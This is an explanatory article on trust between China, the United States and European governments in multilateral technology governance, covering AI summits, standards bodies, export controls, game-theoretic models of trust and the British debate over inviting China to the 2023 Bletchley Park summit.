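# Trust between China, the United States and European governments in multilateral technology governance

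## The governments, the forums and the terms used

Multilateral technology governance is the process by which three or more governments set common rules for a technology. A rule may fix a technical detail, such as the form of the signal between a phone and a mast. It may also limit the sale of equipment that has military uses, or specify whom to contact after a serious incident. Companies and engineers do much of this work, and in some forums governments as such have no vote. China, the United States and European governments all take part, though each suspects the others of using the rules for their own ends. They are short of trust, which here means one government's belief that another will cooperate even when it could gain by not doing so.

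### Where the governments meet

Since 2023 the most public of these forums has been a series of summits on artificial intelligence (AI). Britain held the first, at Bletchley Park, to discuss the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Ministers, officials and company heads meet for a few days and issue a joint statement. The summits have no founding treaty or fixed membership, so each host decides whom to invite. At the fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, including China and the United States, and two international organisations endorsed the declaration. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the text contained voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capacity, but no concrete commitments.

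Standards bodies are older and far less visible. Through them, companies, experts or states agree on technical specifications, from the size of a freight container to the encryption of a phone call. *The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021) lists three formal international bodies: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which had published more than 22,000 standards by then, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Other bodies have less official standing but just as much practical influence. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks, and the Internet Engineering Task Force does the same for the internet. The members of the ITU, a UN agency, are states. In ISO, each country has one seat, which its national standards body fills. Companies join 3GPP, and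 almost anyone with an email address can take part in the Internet Engineering Task Force.

Export-control groups try to keep sensitive goods away from buyers who might misuse them. One such group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and has 42 members. They keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products that also have military uses), and each member applies the lists through its own licensing law. The United States, the United Kingdom and almost every EU state belong, but China does not. Russia is also a member and can block additions to the lists, because every member must agree to them. Governments that want to move faster act alone or with a few "like-minded" states, a diplomatic term for governments with shared political values and close security ties.

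Every country has a seat at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two AI bodies, and the EU's speaker welcomed the consensus behind them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Neither body can make rules. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts that assesses evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and the other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where all governments can compare policies.

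The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the experts and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. It lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel presented a report it had completed in three months, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

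Some issues reach these larger forums after two governments have discussed them. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. Two months later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the same rule for all members. Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks, tariff cuts and a trade truce among the results of the first two meetings. The Shenzhen meeting took place alongside a summit of Pacific economies, and the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December.

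Such talks run alongside hostile measures. After the Shenzhen meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne reported both the agreement and the restrictions in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent saw no contradiction between them.

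### Treaties, declarations and standards

The texts that come out of these forums differ greatly in legal weight, and their titles do not reliably show it. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines a treaty as a written agreement, whatever its title, between states or between international organisations with the power to make one. International law must govern the agreement, and the parties must have meant it to create legal rights and duties. The 1984 Joint Declaration, in which Britain and China settled the return of Hong Kong, is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment only states aspirations.

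Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state, which must also ratify it by formally consenting to be bound, often after a vote in parliament. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and give them a way to complain. The Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU but not China. Only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member, has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members, before it takes effect. The treaty does not cover national defence,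 and parties need not apply it to the protection of their national security, although these are the areas where governments that distrust one another would most want assurance.

Legal force does not guarantee that a government will comply. The British government considers China to be "in a state of non-compliance" with the Joint Declaration, the 1984 treaty on Hong Kong. The House of Lords Library (2023) traces this judgement to the national security law of 2020. China's foreign ministry had already said in 2017 that the treaty was a historical document with no practical significance. No international court can rule on the dispute unless both governments consent.

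A political declaration, such as the New Delhi text, records what governments intend and creates no legal duty. Declarations appeal to governments because they can be agreed quickly. No parliament has to ratify one, and a government can sign without fear of later being accused of breaking the law. A government that ignores a declaration may lose some reputation, or find that other governments ignore the declaration in turn.

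A technical standard specifies how a product or process should work. It is not binding in itself, but it can determine who sells in a market, partly because of how regulators use it. When a European standard supports an EU product law, a manufacturer who follows the standard is presumed to meet the law's requirements. A manufacturer who does not follow it has to prove compliance another way, which usually costs more.

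World trade law spreads the effect across borders. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which binds every member of the World Trade Organization, calls on countries to base their regulations on international standards, as Teleanu explains, so that national rules do not needlessly obstruct imports. A country may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose, but the agreement still favours a firm whose design already matches the standard. That firm can sell one product in many countries, while its competitor has to pay for a redesign. Customers also favour standard designs. No network operator would buy a mast that cannot connect to ordinary phones, even if the law allowed it.

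### How a standard is made

A traveller who lands in Shanghai with a phone bought in Manchester can switch it on and connect to a Chinese network within a minute or so. The phone, the mast and her home operator's computers may come from companies in three different countries. They work together because engineers from those companies and their competitors had agreed on the details in 3GPP years earlier.

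A member company proposes a new feature, and at least four members have to back the proposal and promise to contribute. It then goes to a working group on a subject such as radio signals or security. The group's engineers meet several times a year and bring written contributions, including simulations, measurements and draft wording. Many of them work for competing companies, and each company would like the final text to resemble what its laboratory has already built.

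The chair of a 3GPP group looks for consensus, which means that nobody sustains a serious objection. This is easier to reach than unanimity, because a company that dislikes a compromise can let it pass. If objections continue, the group can vote, and a proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast. Finished text goes to a plenary meeting for approval. 3GPP then freezes it as part of a numbered release, so that manufacturers have a fixed document to build from. Standards organisations in Europe, China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and India publish the specifications as their own. The Chinese and European standards are therefore in substance the same text, which is why a traveller's phone works in Shanghai.

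ISO follows a similar process, but its members represent countries rather than companies. National bodies vote on whether to take up a proposal, their experts draft it in a working group, and a committee debates successive versions. The draft then goes to a ballot of the national members. It passes if two-thirds of the votes cast by countries active in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Each country has one vote, so Luxembourg's counts as much as China's. The process commonly takes about three years from proposal to publication. The Internet Engineering Task Force does not hold formal votes. Its chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus", sometimes by asking the people in the room to hum.

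### Who acts for Europe, Washington and Beijing

The governments of the European Union make some decisions jointly and others separately. The European Commission proposes and enforces laws for a market of about 450 million people, and the European Parliament and ministers from the 27 member states adopt them. These institutions also run trade policy. In 2019 the Commission described China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival, and the EU has kept that description. But the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and with it many of the decisions that matter most to the Chinese and US governments. For example, the Dutch government, not the Commission, decides whether the Dutch company ASML may ship its advanced chip-making machines to China.

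The EU and its member states often both take part in international meetings. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the EU and, separately, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. At the UN General Assembly, where the EU has no vote, one member state speaks for all 27. Denmark did so when the Assembly created the AI panel, and Cyprus did so when the Assembly appointed the panel's experts. Cyprus also spoke that day for Australia, Canada, South Korea and a dozen other countries, while the United Kingdom spoke only for itself.

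Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020 and sets its own China policy. That July it decided to remove the equipment of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. Britain also had a commercial reason to maintain good relations with China, which was its fourth-largest trading partner in 2022. The two countries traded £111 billion of goods and services that year, according to the House of Lords Library. In March 2023 the government called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" and said it would protect national security, align with allies and engage with Beijing. A committee of MPs had wanted the government to call China a "threat", but ministers replied that it was "impossible, impractical, and unwise to sum up China in one word". The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised to cooperate, compete and challenge.

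The US and Chinese governments have internal divisions too. The US Commerce Department writes the export rules and keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports of US goods, software or technology need a licence, while the White House negotiates with Xi. Bessent spoke openly of differences between his Treasury and the Commerce Department over AI chips, then played them down in November 2026, AsiaOne reported. In China, the State Council (the central government's cabinet), a national standards agency and the industry ministry set priorities for technical standards, while companies do most of the drafting. The official description of this system, in Teleanu's translation, is "market-driven, government-led". Foreign engineers therefore cannot always tell how much of a Chinese company's proposal is commercial and how much is state policy.

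### Turning points, 2012 to December 2026

- **October 2012:** The intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives urges American network operators not to buy from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.
- **June 2013:** Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, discloses the scale of American electronic surveillance abroad.
- **September 2015:** Obama and Xi agree that neither government will steal commercial secrets by hacking.
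- **May 2019:** The United States puts Huawei on the Entity List.
- **July 2020:** The United Kingdom decides to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G networks by the end of 2027.
- **October 2022:** The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.
- **November 2023:** China, the United States, the EU and 26 other countries endorse the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.
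- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi agree in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.
- **November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year.

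## What trust between governments is, and how much of it cooperation needs

Trust is only one of many reasons governments cooperate. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as one state's belief that another is "willing to reciprocate cooperation" (quoted in E-International Relations, *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*), and mistrust as the belief that it is not. These beliefs come in degrees. A government may think a partner is 90 per cent likely to keep its word, or 30 per cent, and what it can safely do depends on that likelihood.

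A trustworthy government may still have something to gain from cheating, such as a stolen design or a head start in a market, but it values continued cooperation more. *Risk and Trust* (2012), a survey of the philosophical literature, traces this view of trust as calculation to Thomas Hobbes. It also describes a second tradition, in which people rely on one another out of habit or moral conviction without working out the odds. The first view fits foreign ministries better, because they employ people to work out the odds.

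### Reliance, checking, shared interests and friendship

A government can rely on another without trusting it. In *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (2012), Kenneth Lieberthal, an American specialist on China, and Wang Jisi, a Chinese specialist on the United States, each described his own government's suspicions, and neither edited the other's account. Wang reported angry debate in China about the country's huge holdings of US government debt, with people using words such as "cheating" and "plundering". Beijing still bought more of the debt because its economic leaders saw few alternatives.

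Verification is any means of checking whether a party does what it agreed to do. If inspectors can watch a rival dismantle its missiles, the government that sent them does not need to think well of the rival's intentions, but it still needs trust for whatever the inspectors cannot see. Most serious agreements involve both verification and trust.

Shared interest can also make trust unnecessary. Rathbun (2011) points out in *Before Hegemony* that two states that both want to fight a common enemy are not exchanging favours, so neither has to wonder whether the other will repay one. Companies that agree on the format of a mobile signal are in a similar position, since none of them gains by departing from it. But trust matters if one company's equipment may contain a backdoor, because the company or its government could gain by cheating.

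Trust can also take the form of goodwill between leaders. In *Roundtable XI-4*, Jervis (2019) wrote that every negotiator he had talked to stressed personal relations, while most academic theories ignored them. One exception is Nicholas Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies*, which argues that leaders of enemy states can come to trust each other by meeting and bonding face to face. Wheeler's main example of success is the relationship between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War. He also covers the contacts between Barack Obama and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2009 and 2010, which achieved no breakthrough. In a review of the book, van de Wetering calls such relationships fickle.

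Wheeler's third case, the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, suggests why friendship between leaders is not the same as trust between governments. They met warmly in Lahore in February 1999. Within months their armies were fighting at Kargil, where Pakistani troops had occupied heights on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. How much Sharif knew of the operation is still in dispute, so Vajpayee could have judged him correctly and still been wrong about what Pakistan would do. The same caution applies to the meetings between Trump and Xi.

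Governments can distrust each other's long-term intentions and still cooperate sincerely on current issues, as China and the United States were doing in 2012. Lieberthal and Wang called this "strategic distrust", the belief that the other side will pursue its long-term goals at the expense of one's own core interests. "Strategic" here means long-term, not specifically military. They found the belief better established in Beijing than in Washington, where most decision-makers still thought a constructive relationship possible. In an interview carried by Public Radio Tulsa (2012), Lieberthal said that Chinese distrust drew more on history and American distrust more on uncertainty about what China would become. These findings predate the US export controls on advanced chips, so they are poor evidence of how strong the distrust is now, but the definition is still useful.

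### The assurance game

Two governments can both prefer an agreement to every alternative and still fail to reach it. Game theorists study this situation as the assurance game, or stag hunt. It complicates the view of Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, who thought trust irrelevant. E-International Relations quotes him as saying that the real question is whether some agreement would leave both sides better off.

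Suppose each of two governments can either make its companies test a powerful AI model before release or let them hurry. If both insist on tests, both avoid accidents and neither falls behind. If one hurries alone, it gains a lead but accepts a greater risk of an accident. If both hurry, they share the risk and neither gains a lead. The worst result for a government is to test while the other hurries. The table shows one government's payoffs, using invented numbers.

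| | The other government tests | The other government hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **This government tests** | R = 4 (mutual cooperation) | S = 0 (being exploited) |
| **This government hurries** | T = 3 (exploiting a cooperator) | P = 2 (mutual defection) |

A government that is sure its partner will cooperate does best to cooperate too, because R is greater than T, but one that expects to be cheated does best to cheat as well, because P is greater than S. For an untrustworthy government, T is greater than R, so it will cheat whatever the other does.

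Now let p be the chance that the other side is trustworthy and will therefore test. Testing brings R with probability p and S otherwise, an average of pR + (1 − p)S. Hurrying brings pT + (1 − p)P. Testing is at least as good when

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

P − S is what a government loses by cooperating when its partner cheats, and R − T is what it loses by cheating when its partner cooperates. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or two-thirds. A government that sees a one-half chance that its partner will cooperate expects 2 from testing and 2.5 from hurrying, so it will hurry, even though it would much prefer that both of them test.

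Inspections lower the threshold for cooperation. Suppose that in 75 per cent of cases inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the honest government to stop testing and hurry too. It then gets P (2) instead of S (0), so the average payoff from being cheated rises to 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5. The loss from trusting a cheat shrinks from 2 to 0.5, and the threshold falls to 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or one-third. The government can cooperate even if it thinks its partner is twice as likely to be dishonest as honest. If inspectors caught 90 per cent of cheats in time, a one-in-six chance of honesty would be enough.

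Barak is partly right, because a better deal also reduces the need for trust. If mutual testing were worth 6 instead of 4, the threshold without inspection would drop from 67 to 40 per cent. However good the deal, the threshold would stay above zero as long as a government could lose something by being cheated.

The formula also assumes that a trustworthy partner will cooperate, but the partner has to make the same calculation. If it doubts the first government's honesty, it may hurry out of fear, which will look just like greed to the first government. Even two trustworthy governments can settle into mutual defection if each expects the other to defect. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, acknowledge this outcome but follow Kydd in setting it aside, because states that trust each other would hardly choose the worse result. That seems reasonable when two governments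 talk regularly, but less so when they have stopped talking.

Cooperation is even harder when governments misjudge each other's conduct. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) surveys models in which cooperation eventually returns if both sides see the same misleading evidence. If each side has only its own faulty information, they can get stuck in conflict. When a government retaliates for an attack that never happened, the government it punishes will see the retaliation as the first attack.

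### What the game leaves out

Nobody can measure p for China or the United States, and officials who tried would also disagree about the payoffs. The game is useful for showing which changes help cooperation, but its figures can't be used to estimate how much trust a real agreement would need.

The game also treats each government as a single decision-maker. Larson (1997) observes in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* that leaders often have political reasons to promote distrust of a foreign enemy, because this can help justify their rule or their policies at home. Such a leader might turn down a good agreement with a partner he privately trusts. Lieberthal and Wang raise a related doubt about whether the other side's leaders would be willing *and able* to use the political capital that a better relationship requires. Even an honest president is a risky partner if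 his legislature may overrule him or he has only months left in office.

Rivals may also care about who gains more. Suppose a government subtracts some fraction, k, of its rival's payoff from its own. If both sides test, it now values the result at 4 − 4k. If it hurries while the rival tests, it still values the result at 3, because the rival gets nothing. Once k is more than a quarter, it prefers to hurry even if it is certain that the rival will test. The assurance game has then become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, and trust cannot sustain the agreement. This is perhaps the most serious objection to applying the model to advanced technology, where a government may see its rival's progress as a danger in itself. In 2012, Lieberthal and Wang listed the narrowing gap in power between China and the United States as one of three sources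 of distrust, along with different political traditions and a poor understanding of how the other government makes decisions.

Only the last of these is a misunderstanding in the ordinary sense. The Diplomat (2012) questioned whether a lack of understanding was the real problem between Beijing and Washington. Two governments may understand each other well and find that their aims conflict.

Multilateral governance involves additional governments. According to Andornino and Caffarena (2024), many countries now side with one power on trade and another on security, and this hedging adds to the general uncertainty. A government at a summit of 86 countries has to judge both how its main rival will behave and how dozens of others will respond if the rival cheats.

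### Costly signals and cheap words

Even a sincere assurance of good intentions gives a rival little reason for trust, because a government with hostile plans would offer the same one. By 2012, China had assured the United States that it did not seek to supplant it, and the Obama administration had assured China that it had no intention of containing it. In Wang's account, the American assurance achieved little. Chinese officers weighed it against the US ships and aircraft that were watching their coast more closely than before.

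A costly signal is an act that a government with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A leader planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) uses Gorbachev's policies as its test case. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

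Critics of this theory, who call themselves offensive realists, hold that governments can never be confident of one another's intentions and must prepare for the worst. They object to signalling because a hostile state would willingly make a small concession and wait for a better moment to strike, so the concession proves nothing. A large concession might prove something, but they argue that an honest state would be too frightened to make it. Kydd replies that there is always a concession in between, large enough that a hostile state would not make it and small enough that an honest state would.

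Yoder and Haynes tested the argument in an experiment with 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates. They assigned each player to be either benign, with assurance-game payoffs, or hostile, earning most by exploiting a cooperator. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The game had two rounds. The first served as the signal, and its payoffs ranged from a fifth to twice those of the second, which paid up to a dollar.

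First-round cooperation was a credible signal only when the stakes were high enough to deter hostile players but low enough for benign players to risk. A hostile player who pretended to be benign gave up 33 cents for every dollar at stake in the first round, whatever her partner did. If her partner was benign and believed her, she gained an extra 67 cents for every dollar at stake in the second round. With one benign partner in three, that gain averaged about 22 cents. Pretending was therefore profitable only when first-round stakes were below about two-thirds of second-round stakes. When first-round stakes reached about twice second-round stakes, cooperating became too risky for benign players as well. Between those limits, only a benign player had reason to cooperate, so her partner could take cooperation as evidence that she was benign.

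The students behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but cooperated much less than it predicts. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest, so cooperating at higher stakes was better evidence that a player was benign. Pairs of benign players cooperated in the second round most often when the first-round stakes were middling, but even then only a little over 40 per cent of the time, or 54 per cent when initial trust was high. When initial trust was low, between 60 and 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate at middling stakes.

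Excessive suspicion seems to explain part of the shortfall. Players defected in 43 per cent of moves where a rational benign player would have cooperated at once. When initial trust was high and first-round stakes were fairly small, players who cooperated at the start earned 91 cents on average, while those who defected earned 65. The defectors also learned less from their partners. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their trust by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated themselves, and they guessed the partner's type correctly less often.

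Yoder and Haynes concede that ministers, who have advisers and experience, might come closer to the theory than undergraduates do. But the students in the laboratory did not have to defend their choices to a parliament. The finding that costlier signals persuade more people probably holds for governments too, though the exact rates of cooperation probably do not. The suspicious students do resemble the Cold War leaders in Larson's work. Larson warns that distrust may lead policy-makers to dismiss a rival's cooperative signals, and so to miss the evidence that would have changed their minds. She recommends a series of limited agreements in which each side can test the other's good faith without risking much, or unilateral concessions that form part of a consistent policy.

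Scholars disagree about how often unjustified distrust prevents governments from reaching agreements. Larson argues in *Anatomy of Mistrust* that the United States and the Soviet Union had compatible goals on several occasions but failed to agree because they lacked trust. Kydd argues in his book that most of the growing mistrust in the early Cold War was justified because the Soviet leadership was not trustworthy. Both accept that unjustified distrust can prevent an agreement, but they disagree about how to interpret failed negotiations. The same question arises whenever talks between Beijing and Washington break down.

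### Does trust come before cooperation or after it?

Larson and Kydd both write as though a government needs some trust before it can cooperate. Many scholars of international institutions, following Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), think trust comes later. They argue that governments create institutions because they distrust one another. An institution collects information about who is keeping the rules, and it makes future dealings valuable enough that a member who cheats loses by it. Each government then sees that the others have an interest in keeping their promises, and comes to trust them.

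Rathbun, in *Trust in International Cooperation*, rejects that sequence. He notes in his earlier article that if institutions were a response to distrust, members of the European Union should distrust one another more than other states do. A government that hands over control of policy exposes itself to the others, which it would not do without some trust. Rathbun therefore separates strategic trust, which depends on information about a particular partner's interests, from generalised trust, a person's broad belief that others are mostly trustworthy. He uses generalised trust to explain why American politicians facing the same circumstances disagreed sharply about joining the League of Nations and founding the United Nations.

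The European example supports Rathbun's argument less than it appears to. France and West Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1951, six years after the war, when neither had much reason to trust the other. Trust, as far as anyone can date it, developed after this close supervision began. Both of Rathbun's cases also come from one country's politics. He says a government can easily have generalised trust and still distrust a particular rival, and generalised trust explains little in such a case.

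The evidence from Beijing and Washington is a problem for the opposite, institutional view. By 2012 the two governments held more than sixty regular dialogues a year, and Obama had met his counterpart, Hu Jintao, ten times. Lieberthal and Wang concluded that this contact had not produced trust about long-term intentions, and that the problem was arguably getting worse. A defender of the institutional view could answer that most dialogues expose neither side to any loss, so neither learns how the other behaves when it could gain by cheating. That is a fair answer, but it implies that contact alone does not build trust.

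The kind of agreement being negotiated matters more than the dispute suggests. Rathbun's argument concerns open-ended promises, such as a pledge to defend an ally against an attack that nobody can foresee. He accepts that strategic trust may be enough where exchanges are frequent and each side soon finds out whether the other has delivered. Much technical cooperation works this way. Two governments that warn each other about flaws in widely used software can start with a minor flaw, see whether a warning comes back, and stop if it does not. The first exchange takes very little trust, and later ones can rely on the record of earlier ones. *New Perspectives on Trust in International Conflicts*, by Wille, Simon and colleagues, with Wheeler and Rathbun among the contributors, explores the possibility that trust can develop even in the middle of a conflict. The laboratory results still give reason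 for caution about slow confidence-building, since pairs that began with little trust often failed even when the first step was the right size.

### One declaration, two motives

Suppose two rival governments sign a declaration that commits them to testing powerful AI models before release. The first government fears an accident that would hurt everyone. The second expects the tests to slow the first government's companies while its own catch up. Both have signed the same text, and each can publicly praise the other.

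Neither signature is evidence of trust, because a government takes no risk by merely signing a declaration. The signatures are not costly signals either, because a government that meant to cheat would have signed as readily. Whether either government is trustworthy depends on what it would want to do if the other kept its word. The first would still want to test, because an accident caused by its own companies would be just as bad. The second would want to speed up while its rival complied. It prefers exploiting the other's cooperation (T) to mutual cooperation (R), so it is untrustworthy by Kydd's definition, although it has not yet broken any promise.

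Governments with opposite motives can sometimes still trust each other, because trust is a belief about what another government will do and does not require admiring its reasons. Suppose instead that the second government does not care about accidents but signs because it wants to be seen as a responsible power. If it values that reputation more than a lead in the market, it will test as long as others do, and the first government can reasonably trust it. That trust would be fragile, because it depends on the reputation remaining valuable and on cheating being detected.

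Evidence of trust would come after the signing, if the first government held back a finished model without knowing whether its rival was doing the same. But an outside observer would be unable to tell whether the government delayed the model because it trusted its rival to wait or because it feared the model and would have waited anyway.

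## Why some British lawmakers opposed inviting China to the 2023 AI safety summit

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the Bletchley Park summit in June 2023. His office said it would invite like-minded countries, a phrase that usually excludes China. Yet on 1 November Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared the opening stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, as Henshall reported in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023). Some lawmakers, the most prominent of them from Sunak's own Conservative Party, had tried to keep China out. Both they and the ministers who invited China distrusted Beijing, but they disagreed about how the government should respond to that distrust.

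### An invitation during a spying row

Senior backbenchers were the first to call for China's inclusion. Tobias Ellwood, the Conservative chair of the Commons defence committee, wanted "total buy-in from the start" on strict rules for AI. Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, wanted Britain to understand China's capabilities better and to seek common standards (Devlin, 2023, *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*). In August Darren Jones, the Labour chair of the business committee, proposed a club of the most advanced AI nations that would include China and technology companies. He accepted that tension between Beijing and Washington would keep military AI off the agenda, according to UKTN's *China should be at UK's AI summit, says Labour's Darren Jones*.

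Other parliamentarians were pressing for a harder line. On 13 July the Intelligence and Security Committee, the MPs and peers who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies, published a report on China. The committee wrote that China's intelligence apparatus was almost certainly the largest in the world, and criticised British governments for concentrating on immediate threats while Beijing planned for the long term. Sunak (2023), in *Intelligence and Security Committee Report*, welcomed the committee's work and agreed that China was becoming more authoritarian at home and more assertive abroad, but called it a "challenge" rather than a threat.

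On 10 September the public learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher said he was "completely innocent", and China dismissed the claims as a witch-hunt, as Heren (2023) reported in *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*. Sunak, who was at the G20 summit in India, told the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, that interference in British democracy was unacceptable. The next day Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, objected to China's attendance in an interview, Channel 4 News' *‘I don’t believe [China] should be at the AI summit’* (2023).

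The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation on 19 September. He said Britain could not keep its public safe from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology, HuffPost UK reported. When reporters asked whether China now counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman replied that China was an authoritarian country and a significant challenge, and that Britain should engage with it only when this served the British public, according to LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023).

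Beijing accepted the invitation. On 26 October, six days before the summit, former prime minister Liz Truss published a letter asking Sunak to reconsider. She wrote that she was "deeply disturbed" that he would welcome a state that had used technology to oppress millions of people. City A.M.'s *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* quoted the letter at length. Sunak defended the invitation in a speech the same day, and Downing Street said that its position had not changed.

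### How many objected

The Independent, the Press Association and PoliticsHome named only two lawmakers who opposed the invitation, Truss and Duncan Smith, but there were probably others. PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit* reported that some "hawkish Conservative MPs" had accused the government of failing to think long term about China, a fault the Intelligence and Security Committee had also found in July. After the summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, acknowledged in the Commons that members on both sides of the House might have had real concerns. MPs never voted on the invitation, and no list of opponents exists.

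Lawmakers who were hostile to Beijing did not always oppose the invitation. China had sanctioned Duncan Smith, four other Conservative MPs and two peers in 2021, according to the House of Lords Library. Three of the other four MPs, Nusrat Ghani, Neil O'Brien and Tom Tugendhat, were ministers in the government that issued the invitation. One of the peers, Lord Alton, reminded the Lords of his own sanctions on 11 September, in a speech about Xinjiang, Tibet, Taiwan and Hong Kong. The speech is in Hansard, Parliament's official record (*Security Update Debate*, 2023). Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had long wanted a tougher policy on China, called the invitation "broadly good news" (Forrest and Devlin, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, 2023).

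The critics made several claims, any one of which could be true even if the others were false. Some mattered much more than others to a meeting that ended in a political declaration.

### Would China keep its word?

Truss told Sunak that "no reasonable person" would expect China to "abide by anything agreed at this kind of summit", because of its "cavalier attitude to international law". Her view had some official support, since the British government held that China was failing to comply with the 1984 treaty on Hong Kong. China's record of keeping its promises about hacking is harder to judge.

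Several supporters of the invitation shared her pessimism. Jones thought that Americans would reject an international regulator partly because they feared China would "just do what it wants anyway", so he aimed for a club without enforcement powers. Seely saw a risk that Chinese officials would learn what everyone else was doing and then "do their own thing", but he thought it would be worse to exclude them before talks had begun. Sunak said only that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without "at least trying" to engage all the leading powers.

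If Truss was right, the harm to Britain depended on what China was being asked to sign. A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, whom Sunak had appointed to prepare it, told MPs that the declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). The signatories endorsed principles and promised to work together, but they set no limits on models and gave nobody inspection rights.

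In the assurance game, the more a government stands to lose if its partner cheats, the more it needs to trust that partner. Britain did not slow its own companies or relax an export control in return for China's signature, so if Beijing ignored the declaration, Britain would be in roughly the same position as if China had not attended. A host with almost nothing to lose from a breach can sensibly invite a government it expects to cheat. Truss may have been right about China's intentions, but her prediction was a weak reason to withdraw the invitation.

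This would have been a much better reason to oppose the invitation if Britain had gone on to rely on the text. Donelan came close to doing so in her statement to MPs on 9 November, printed in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). She said sceptics had claimed that China would not come, would never sign and would not agree to keep collaborating, and that it had done all three. But Truss had predicted that China would break its word after giving it, so China's signature could not prove her wrong.

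The government also accepted unenforceable promises from companies. Nine AI developers agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test their next models before release. Clifford conceded that they could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow", but Donelan called the agreement a game changer. A government can tell whether a company has kept such a promise, because its testers either get access to the model or do not, but China's promise to help make AI safe and "human-centric" gave British officials much less to check.

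### AI as a means of state control

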